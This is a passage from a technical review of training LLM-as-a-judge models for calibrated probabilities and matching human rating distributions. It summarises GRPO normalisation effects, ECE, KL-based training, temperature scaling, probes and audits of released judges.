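Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found with the logarithmic reward that this division can ruin calibration even when the reward is proper.

They first simulated 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own fixed chance of a yes. Standard GRPO pushed the model's predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available, and produced a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not notice the poor calibration.

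The cause is that the division shrinks some penalties more than others. When a judge's statements cluster around 70% for B, small differences between them change the reward more if the rater picks A than if the rater picks B. Dividing by that larger spread weakens the votes for A. Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that the update then rewards. For two outcomes and tightly clustered statements, it reduces under either reward to approximately

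odds rewarded = true odds × odds of the current statement

If 70% of raters prefer B and the judge already states 70%, the update pushes it towards 84%. Once it states 84%, the next update pushes it towards 93%, and further updates keep pushing it towards certainty.

Dropping the division fixes this. Subtracting the group's average is harmless, since on average it only makes the update slightly smaller. Ye and colleagues confirmed this when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast events. Without the division, its probabilities were better and its accuracy was about the same. A company that keeps the division could therefore announce that it trains its judge with a proper reward and still release an overconfident judge.

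### What calibration error measures

The errors above are expected calibration errors (ECE), the most common summary of calibration. A tester sorts judgments into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (judgments in bin / all judgments) × |share correct − average confidence|

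Suppose a judge states 90% confidence in 60 judgments and gets 48 (80%) right, and states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the judgments gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A judge can get a perfect ECE without looking at the answers. Imagine a test in which half the pairs have 90% of raters in favour of B and the other half are evenly split. Overall, 70% of votes go to B. Here are three judges, scored against individual votes:

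| Judge | Statement on the two kinds of pair | ECE | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.790 |
| Informed | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.830 |
| Informed but overconfident | 97% and 57% | 0.07 | 0.825 |

The ECE cannot distinguish the base-rate judge from the informed one, and it ranks the overconfident judge last even though that judge is much more useful than the base-rate one. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report the ECE but do not use it to choose between methods.

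The Brier reward handles all three correctly. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains that any proper score splits into a calibration error and a refinement error, and the refinement error is lower when the predictions separate different cases well. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate, so the two aims can conflict. If a company published only an ECE for its flagship's judgments, readers would not know whether the model could tell cases apart or had merely learned the base rate.

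The ECE also depends on what counts as correct. Li and colleagues trained their judges to predict how raters' votes would split, but computed the ECE against majority verdicts, leaving out ties. If Baan and colleagues are right, that measure penalises a judge for honestly reporting disagreement. They suggest comparing the judge's distribution with the distribution of human votes on each item instead, which requires many votes per item.

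### Matching a full set of ratings

Many judges give a rating from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two answers. In that case, a distributional judge has to give a probability for each rating.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, an earlier version of *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, train for this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If h₁ to h₅ are the shares of raters who gave each rating and j₁ to j₅ are the judge's probabilities, the divergence is

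KL = h₁ log(h₁/j₁) + h₂ log(h₂/j₂) + … + h₅ log(h₅/j₅)

A rating that nobody gave contributes nothing directly. The total is zero when the judge matches the raters exactly and positive otherwise. In this example, ten people have rated one answer:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | KL from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Judge with a broad spread | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 0.06 |
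| Confident judge | 1% | 2% | 5% | 85% | 7% | 0.57 |

Both judges assign the highest probability to a rating of 4, so they would score equally on a test of accuracy. The confident judge's KL is nine times as high, mainly because it gave only 7% to a rating that 30% of people chose.

KL matching is closely related to the logarithmic reward. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average logarithmic penalty over individual ratings equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the raters. Training on one rating at a time therefore has the same ideal solution as training on the whole distribution. In practice, Chen and colleagues' method differs because it reads the judge's probabilities directly from its scores for the possible rating tokens. They can then use ordinary supervised training, which avoids GRPO and its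 normalisation problem.

They also add a term that rewards agreement with the most common rating, to stabilise training. This moves the ideal answer away from the true split. If the KL term has a weight of 0.8 and the majority term 0.2, the judge's best answer for a 70–30 split is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. The combined objective therefore favours some overconfidence unless the KL term has a weight of 1.

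KL doesn't account for how far apart ratings are. If every rater gives a 4, a judge that puts 80% on 4 and 20% on 5 has the same KL as one that puts 80% on 4 and 20% on 1. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) adds the ranked probability score to its reward for ordered scales like this. The score compares the judge's and raters' probabilities of a rating of at most 1, at most 2, and so on, and sums the squared differences. The penalty is 0.04 for the judge with 20% on 5 and 0.12 for the judge with 20% on 1.

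### What the theory leaves open

A proper reward trains the judge to predict the votes of the people who supplied them. Suppose 80% of experts and 40% of laypeople prefer B. An honest judge would report 60% if the two groups vote in equal numbers, but 44% if there are nine laypeople for every expert, which reverses the verdict. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each group should get, so Li and colleagues had to choose weights for their simulated raters. They used seven personas, including a safety advocate and a champion of concision, and gave an "everyday user" four times the weight of each of the others.

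Random noise in the votes is a smaller problem, because errors on different pairs tend to cancel out over a large training set. Tao and colleagues found that one vote per item worked as well as the full distribution of votes for adjusting the confidence of already-trained classifiers. In full training, however, a large model may also memorise individual votes. If it repeatedly sees the same pair with a single vote for B, it gets the highest reward on that pair by giving B a probability of 100%.

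More votes do not correct a systematic error. If raters favour long answers, a judge that honestly predicts their votes will favour long answers too. If one in ten labels on a factual question is wrong, a judge earns the most reward by stating 90%, even when it is certain of the answer.

Majority labels distort the target in the other direction. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one group of items had a true split of 70–30, and adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels. Its expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its ECE against labels drawn from the true split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A company that made the same adjustment to its judge could measure an improvement in calibration even though the judge had become worse at representing people.

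A judge that is calibrated on one set of answers can also be miscalibrated on another, unless it states the right probability for every answer. For example, a judge that has learned to state 70% because 70% of the answers in training were correct will be 20 points too confident on a harder set where half are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was well calibrated across a broad set of mathematics problems, but it gave answers to the hardest problems an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were.

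## Experiments in training judges for calibration and human disagreement

The proofs behind the Brier and logarithmic rewards assume unlimited votes. Researchers have since tested how well training works with a limited number, mostly on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are far smaller than flagship models, but a university group can afford to retrain one several times and compare the results.

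### Ten votes on 5,000 questions, or one vote on 50,000

Li and colleagues, who work at Google, Google DeepMind, Scale AI and four universities, ran the most detailed experiment. They trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the probability that a rater would prefer answer B to answer A. The questions came from JudgeLM, a collection of instructions with answers from 11 open models.

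The researchers used 50,000 votes for each training method. For supervised fine-tuning, they used ten votes on each of 5,000 questions and trained the model to write the share that favoured B. For reinforcement learning, they used one vote on each of 50,000 questions and trained the model with the Brier or logarithmic reward. They then tested every judge on 1,000 other questions with ten votes each.

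For comparison, they took probabilities from the untrained models in several ways. They asked for a number outright, asked for reasoning and then a number, ran the judge 30 times and counted its verdicts, and read off the probability the model gave to writing "A" or "B". They also tried temperature scaling, which corrects those token probabilities with a single adjustment.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
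|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 78% | 0.118 | 0.182 | 67% | 0.185 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 79% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72% | 0.169 |
| Share of 30 verdicts | 0.122 | 79% | 0.137 | 0.184 | 73% | 0.208 |
| Raw token probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 74% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74% | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 83% | 0.134 |
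| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 0.103 | 82% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81% | 0.110 |
| Trained on logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82% | 0.147 |
| Trained on Brier reward | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 86% | 0.102 |

The squared error compares the judge's probability with the actual share of votes, and agreement is how often its verdict matched the majority. The Brier reward performed best on both measures for both models. It halved Qwen's squared error relative to raw token probabilities and raised its agreement by 12 points. Estimating the probability by counting repeated verdicts did badly, and running the judge 30 times instead of ten made little difference.

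Even the best judge, with a squared error of 0.076, typically missed the vote share by about 28 percentage points. Some of that error is chance, because ten votes are a small sample, but chance can add at most 0.025 to the squared error. Without it, the typical miss would still be at least about 23 points. A judge like that could often distinguish a lopsided pair from a contested one, but it could not reliably distinguish 60–40 from 80–20.

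Reinforcement learning also used ten times as many questions. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 questions with ten votes each. This judge beat the untrained model but did worse than the one trained on 50,000 questions, so at least part of the advantage came from the variety of questions. That is convenient for AI companies, since most preference data contain only one vote per comparison.

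These figures may understate what the reward can do, because Li and colleagues used GRPO and don't report whether they dropped its division by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division can ruin calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds for B, log(p/(1 − p)), by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. An engineer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples and applies it to every later judgment, without changing the model's weights.

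On Gemma, this simple correction gave a calibration error (ECE) of 0.0827, compared with 0.0879 for the best trained judge and 0.0869 for the untrained model when asked to reason first. Gaps of about half a percentage point or less are too small to rank methods on a test of 1,000 questions, so retraining all of Gemma's weights brought no measurable gain in ECE over adjusting one number. On Qwen, which began with much worse calibration, training gave a clearly lower error than the correction, 0.102 compared with 0.153.

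Li and colleagues computed the ECE against majority verdicts, which penalises honest reports of disagreement, so squared error is a fairer measure here. On squared error, the Brier-trained judge beat temperature scaling by 9% on Gemma and 24% on Qwen. The other three trained Gemma judges did worse than temperature scaling, so the benefit of training on this measure depended on the reward.

Temperature scaling also cannot change which answer the judge favours, because dividing the log-odds by T never moves a probability across 50%. Gemma's agreement with the majority stayed at 81% after scaling, while training raised it to 87%. A single temperature cannot correct both errors in a judge that is overconfident about essays and underconfident about mathematics.

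A temperature fitted to majority labels comes out too low because those labels leave out disagreement. Tao and colleagues proved this under simplifying assumptions and saw it in an image classifier, where the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full votes. In a two-way choice, a raw confidence of 99% would become 91% at the lower temperature and 81% at the higher one.

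*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found the same pattern on images and sentence pairs. In all nine configurations, a temperature fitted to single labels did worse than one fitted to the human vote shares, by 0.002 to 0.134 in Brier score. A company that kept only its majority labels can still partly correct for this. Tao and colleagues softened such labels using the model's confidence, which cut the calibration error against individual votes by 9% to 77%. Using the full vote shares and a more flexible correction cut it by 55% to 87%.

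### Gemini's votes in place of people's

Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, generated all the votes in Li and colleagues' training data by playing the seven personas, with the "everyday user" counted four times.

Suppose a judge compares a short answer with a long, detailed one. The everyday user and the champion of concision vote for the short answer, and the other five personas vote for the long one. After weighting, the short answer gets five votes in ten, so the judge earns the most reward by stating 50%. If the researchers had weighted the personas equally, the short answer would have got two votes in seven, and the judge would have learned to state 29%. The disagreement in the data therefore depends partly on seven short prompts and their weights. People also differ in ways the prompts leave out, such as what they already know about the subject.

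A model's prediction of how people will disagree can also be wrong. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models with human labels on 2,000 texts and found a persistent gap between the models' label distributions and people's. The models were not assigned personas, which might have narrowed the gap, but the result is still a reason to check simulated votes against real ones before training on them.

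Using Gemini's votes also biases the comparison in favour of training. The trained judges had seen 50,000 examples of Gemini's votes and the untrained judges had seen none, and Gemini supplied the test labels too. Part of the rise in agreement therefore probably comes from imitating Gemini. If Gemini favours longer answers, for example, the trained judge would learn to favour them too and would score higher on this test as a result.

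Li and colleagues tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with votes from three human experts each. The Brier-trained Gemma judge matched the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 65% for JudgeLM-7B, an earlier judge trained on the full JudgeLM collection. This suggests that the skill carried over from Gemini's judgments to people's. But the comparison doesn't include Gemma and Qwen before training, so we can't tell how much of the 73% came from the training.

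The judges also look weaker on a second measure, the F1 score, which here gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie". GPT-4 scored 0.618. The Brier-trained Gemma judge scored 0.622, but the Brier-trained Qwen judge scored only 0.556, probably because a judge that outputs probabilities rarely produces a tie.

A judge's high agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often one person agrees with the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that language-model judges can appear to outdo people on contested items because of a mismatched human baseline or the way researchers select the items. With matched baselines, humans led overall on all three of its benchmarks.

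None of this tests whether the judges' probabilities match how human votes split. The closest is a side experiment on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Human voters preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor, Gemma 1.1, 43.4% of the time, and the trained judge that came closest predicted 36.6%. A judge could get this average right while being wrong about most individual pairs. A better test would use data like those in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human votes on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. It also had people rate single answers, and found that existing judges' scores tracked those ratings less well where people disagreed.

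### Matching the spread of human ratings

Chen and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and Huawei, trained judges on human votes. Their loss combines the KL divergence from the distribution of raters' votes with a smaller term for the most common label. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with this loss and compared them with the same models trained only on the most common label.

Five ratings of an item give only a rough estimate of how the population would rate it, so a judge that matches them exactly will also learn sampling noise. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues replaced each observed distribution during training with the nearby distribution that least favoured the judge's current prediction. If raters split 60–40 and the judge predicts 80–20, for example, the target could move to about 42–58 at the widest setting they tried, which penalises overconfidence much more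 heavily. Dropping this step raised Qwen's KL divergence from 0.52 to 0.64 on one dataset, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 on another.

The experiments used four datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, five people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries, and MT-Bench contains choices between chatbot answers. The table gives the average KL divergence from the distribution of human judgments, where lower is better.

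| Judge | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained for this | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen, untrained | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen, trained on majority label | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, trained on distribution | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama, trained on majority label | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
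| Llama, trained on distribution | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The small trained judges beat GPT-4o easily, but mostly because KL divergence heavily penalizes certainty. An untrained model often puts nearly all its probability on one rating, so it scores badly whenever some raters chose another. For Qwen, even training on majority labels removed most of the gap.

It is fairer to compare the judges trained to match the distribution with those trained on the majority label. Matching the distribution cut the KL by more than half on the sentence pairs, but by only 18% for Qwen and 12% for Llama on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is the dataset most like a flagship model's work as a judge, but it also has the least human data per comparison, with only one vote guaranteed. The distribution-trained judges' accuracy stayed within about two points of the majority-trained judges' and was usually slightly higher.

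Lyu and colleagues found that in 807 of SummEval's 1,600 records the five crowd workers' ratings are identical copies, and that the crowd's average ratings are essentially unrelated to the experts'. Chen and colleagues describe their SummEval ratings as coming from both groups, so some of the agreement their judges learned to predict may come from a copying error.

A judge could instead output just an average rating and a standard deviation, as the model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. That model learns from four datasets with several votes per comparison. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings often form separate clusters, with one group giving a high score and another a low one. An average and a standard deviation can't show that split, so a judge has to predict the whole distribution to represent it.

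### Corrections that leave the judge's weights alone

Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling or any similar correction. Lyu and colleagues did so in 2026, on 14 benchmarks with several human ratings per item. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and people's, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.83 when the two have nothing in common. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

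| Method | What it adjusts | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | Nothing | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | One number | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | A few dozen numbers applied to the output | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | Up to 115,000 parameters at one layer | 0.352 |
| Chen and colleagues' training, re-created | 10.1 million parameters across all layers | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can move probability from one rating to another, for example when a judge gives too many 3s. Human-Residual Steering, Lyu and colleagues' own method, adds a small learned correction to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The rest of the computation then runs as usual.

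Training produced the largest improvement, but Dirichlet calibration achieved about 83% of that improvement without changing the model. Much of that success is less impressive than it looks, because about 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency in SummEval are 5s, and a correction can greatly reduce the distance by learning this. On consistency, Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209, and it could have done so without assessing the summaries any better. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each test item, temperature scaling alone reduced the distance from 0.371 to 0.220, and steering reduced it to 0.198.

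The gains were well below average where people compared answers to coding requests, with the distance falling from 0.641 to 0.576 with Dirichlet calibration and to 0.546 with steering. Each comparison had only three votes, so even a judge that predicted the true split exactly would not have scored zero. Still, grading code is closer to what AI companies need from a judge than labelling sentence pairs is.

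Other researchers have tried different corrections. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, fit regression models that predict the human score from the judge's score and written rationale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small labelled set to match the distribution of a judge's scores to that of human scores. This corrects a judge that is too generous overall, but it doesn't identify which answers people disagree on. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the full pattern of votes across repeated verdicts, so a narrow majority counts for less than a strong consensus. A majority vote, like the one DeepSeek took over V3's six verdicts, discards that information.

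Corrections of this sort also partly work on closed models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* tested three corrections on its GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models, using the 2,000 emotion texts. The most effective correction brought all four models closer to the human labels, but even the best of these models still did much worse than a model fine-tuned for the task.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

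A judge's internal state may contain a better estimate of its reliability than the confidence score it writes. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues tested this at Meta with linear probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). They let a judge reason, recorded its activations (internal numbers) at the last token in one layer, and fit a linear formula, the probe, to predict from them whether the verdict was correct. They trained the probe with a Brier loss and left the judge's weights unchanged.

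The method needs one run of the judge, about a tenth of the computation of collecting ten verdicts. This saving also made it practical to test larger models than the training experiments used. The table gives the ECE of the judge's stated confidence, then the probe's. Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes on data from the first two tests, which cover correctness and human preference, but not on data from the other two.

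| Judge | Correctness | Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.131 → 0.025 | 0.121 → 0.047 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.108 → 0.028 | 0.194 → 0.077 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| Llama Scout, 109 billion | 0.160 → 0.068 | 0.089 → 0.058 | 0.131 → 0.077 | 0.067 → 0.088 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.152 → 0.119 | 0.223 → 0.171 | 0.127 → 0.126 | 0.019 → 0.192 |

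The probes did well on the kinds of question they were trained on. They also did well for three of the four judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with checkable answers. On the easier RewardBench, they made calibration worse for all four. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are right more often there, so their usual high confidence is closer to their actual accuracy, while the probes are too cautious. They consider that caution useful where errors have serious consequences. It is safer than overconfidence, but with an average error of 19 points, the stated probabilities still can't be taken literally.

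The probes were also little better than the judges' stated confidence at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect verdict were drawn at random from JudgeBench, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the correct one more confidence 58.1% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the judge's stated confidence and 50% for guessing. For the Qwen judge, the figures were 71% for the probe and 69% for stated confidence. So the probes mainly corrected the general level of confidence, much as temperature scaling does.

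The same study incidentally tests what happens when a company trains only for better verdicts. It includes the J1 judges, which Meta researchers made by training Llama and Qwen models with reinforcement learning. On JudgeBench, the ECE of the judges' stated confidence was slightly higher than that of the ordinary models, at 0.155 against 0.145 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.113 against 0.107 for Qwen. An 8-billion-parameter version got worse by more, at 0.263 against 0.188. On the correctness test, however, the large Llama judge improved from 0.131 to 0.074. Training a judge to reach better verdicts therefore does not reliably make it better calibrated, which fits the theory. This is relevant to DeepSeek-V4, whose published description mentions no reward for honest probabilities.

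Probes suit a company that wants to know when to trust its grader, because the company has access to the model's activations and outsiders usually don't. But they wouldn't fulfill the forecast, because the calibrated number comes from a probe attached to the flagship rather than from training the flagship itself.

### From small judges to a flagship

Size alone seems to help, but not enough to make the training unnecessary. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was closer to human distributions than the smaller GPT-4o mini on all four datasets. Lyu and colleagues tested untrained Qwen2.5 models on ten of the same benchmarks, and the average distance was 0.567 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.551 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Current flagships are much more capable than these models and may match human distributions more closely before training. They may also learn from fewer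 votes, or memorise single votes more easily.

No known published experiment has trained a flagship-sized general model to be a calibrated judge. Firms have trained decision models, such as Perplexity's and the one Agnihotri and Kapoor used as a training reward, but these only return probabilities. A flagship would still have to write, code and hold conversations after learning to judge.

The published experiments barely test whether training a model as a judge harms its other abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that their training did not harm performance on objective tasks, because the Brier-trained Gemma judge scored 46.6% on JudgeBench, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 44.6% and behind GPT-4o at 50.9%. But they give no score for Gemma before training, so training could have lowered it. JudgeBench also tests only judging, and they did not check whether the model still wrote good answers after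 they updated all its weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method preserves a model's ability to generate text, but they did not test this.

A company would probably run into this problem less than a researcher who trains a model only to judge. It could mix grading tasks into the rest of its post-training, so that training also exercises the model's other abilities. It could also put the judging skill into a small, removable set of added parameters, as Lyu and colleagues did when they re-created Chen and colleagues' training. That would protect the flagship completely, but customers would get the judging skill only if the company shipped the added parameters too.

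Unfamiliar tasks are the harder problem. A flagship model has to judge whatever its users bring, from legal drafts to the logs of another AI agent, and the evidence on transfer is discouraging. Lyu and colleagues report that corrections learned on one benchmark carried over to others only to a limited extent, even among seven benchmarks that all used a five-point scale, and that steering made some accurate predictions inaccurate. Moving to easier questions was enough to make the probes fail on RewardBench. A company could train on hundreds of kinds of judgment so that fewer tasks would be unfamiliar. But Li and colleagues drew their training questions from one collection, and Lyu and colleagues fitted a separate correction to each benchmark, so neither experiment shows how much variety would be enough.

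## How released models perform when tested as judges

Most of the judges in those experiments were small open models that the researchers had adapted, whereas audits of released models test what customers get.

### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 21 models from nine providers made about 541,000 judgments. The models judged paired answers from three datasets. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

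The audit had three protocols:

1. **Agreement.** The judge gives one verdict per pair, and the researchers compare it with the human label.
2. **Consistency.** The judge sees each pair three to five times, in both orders. This shows how often it contradicts itself on an identical prompt, and how often it changes its verdict when the answers swap places. Seventeen of the models took this test.
3. **Bias audit.** The judge sees the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and the researchers check whether its verdicts follow the position or the length of the answers.

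The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero. They also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so the results may understate what those models can do.

### What a kappa of 0.48 means

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.484. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

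An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose people compare 100 pairs, prefer A in 40, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. Suppose also that a judge never declares a tie and picks the people's favourite in 68 of the 80 decided pairs (85%). Over all 100 pairs, it agrees with people 68% of the time. If it picks A 50 times and B 50 times, the agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 40%. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.47.

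Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. Their 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, but their kappa includes them. In the example, kappa on the 80 decided pairs would be 0.70. A kappa near 0.48 on MT-Bench therefore partly reflects disagreement between judges and people about when two answers are equally good.

The table gives results for some of the judges. The flip rate is the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

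| Judge | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 | Not tested |
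| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 | 0.002 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 | 36.7% |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. A model's rank on one is a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, probably because MT-Bench measures how well a judge picks the answer people prefer, while JudgeBench measures how well it picks the correct one.

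### Repeatable and still biased

Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by the answer in a given position. By that definition, Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.192 would mean that one position won about 69% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the model's 19% flip rate on the same benchmark. Even if every flip had favoured the same position, that position would have won only about 59% of the time, assuming few ties. The flip rate is easier to interpret, and Qwen is also the judge most sensitive to order by that measure.

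Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study. Its verdicts on repeated runs of the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A judge can be both repeatable and biased by position because repeating a prompt doesn't change the order of the answers. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but would change its choice every time the answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem in a milder form, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

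A low position bias can also be misleading. Kimi K2.5 had a bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench but changed 9.5% of its verdicts there when the order of the answers changed. Its flips seem to have gone about equally in both directions and so cancelled out in the bias score, but a flip in either direction is an error for someone who relies on a single verdict. Some of the flips were probably noise, since K2.5 was also less consistent than most models on identical prompts.

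The audit found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, whereas studies from 2023 reported large effects. But the correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, so a judge that favours longer answers could still show a correlation near zero if those answers happened to be slightly worse. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt and warn against assuming that the result holds for others.

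A more controlled test keeps the content fixed and varies the style. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test using RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three writing styles. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, chose correctly 91.8% of the time when both answers had the same style, and 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Elaborate writing had a larger effect on JEV, a typed decision model, whose accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

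### When the human raters disagree

A good judge can have a low kappa if human raters disagree with each other. Suppose raters split seven to three on every pair, with the majority preferring A in half the pairs and B in the other half. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, and its kappa would be (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. No judge could score higher on those pairs, so a judge's kappa needs to be compared with a human score.

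*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* provides a human baseline for three software tasks. The researchers measured how well each human rater agreed with the median of the others, then compared this with how well each judge agreed with the human median. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is similar to kappa but penalises small disagreements on the rating scale less than large ones.

| What the judge rates | Held-out person | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
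|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries of Java code | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content of summaries of Python code | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| How well a message describes a code change | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| How well it explains the reason for the change | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

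The alpha of 0.28 in the readability row should be compared with the human baseline, since one person reached only 0.40 against the rest of the panel. On the other tasks people agreed well with one another, so subjectivity can't explain the judges' shortfall there. The judges also fell short on code summaries that every rater had scored identically.

The newer models were no better overall at predicting human ratings than GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large, the judges in the original studies. The comparison slightly favours the older models, because the original researchers had used these same ratings to pick the best of several judges and prompts, and the newer models had to use those prompts unchanged. Even so, a large improvement should have been visible.

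On summaries whose content all three human raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' was close to zero. But choosing summaries because the raters disagreed about them guarantees that the raters will score badly. When the researchers put a held-out person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to choose the contested summaries, that person gained a similar advantage.

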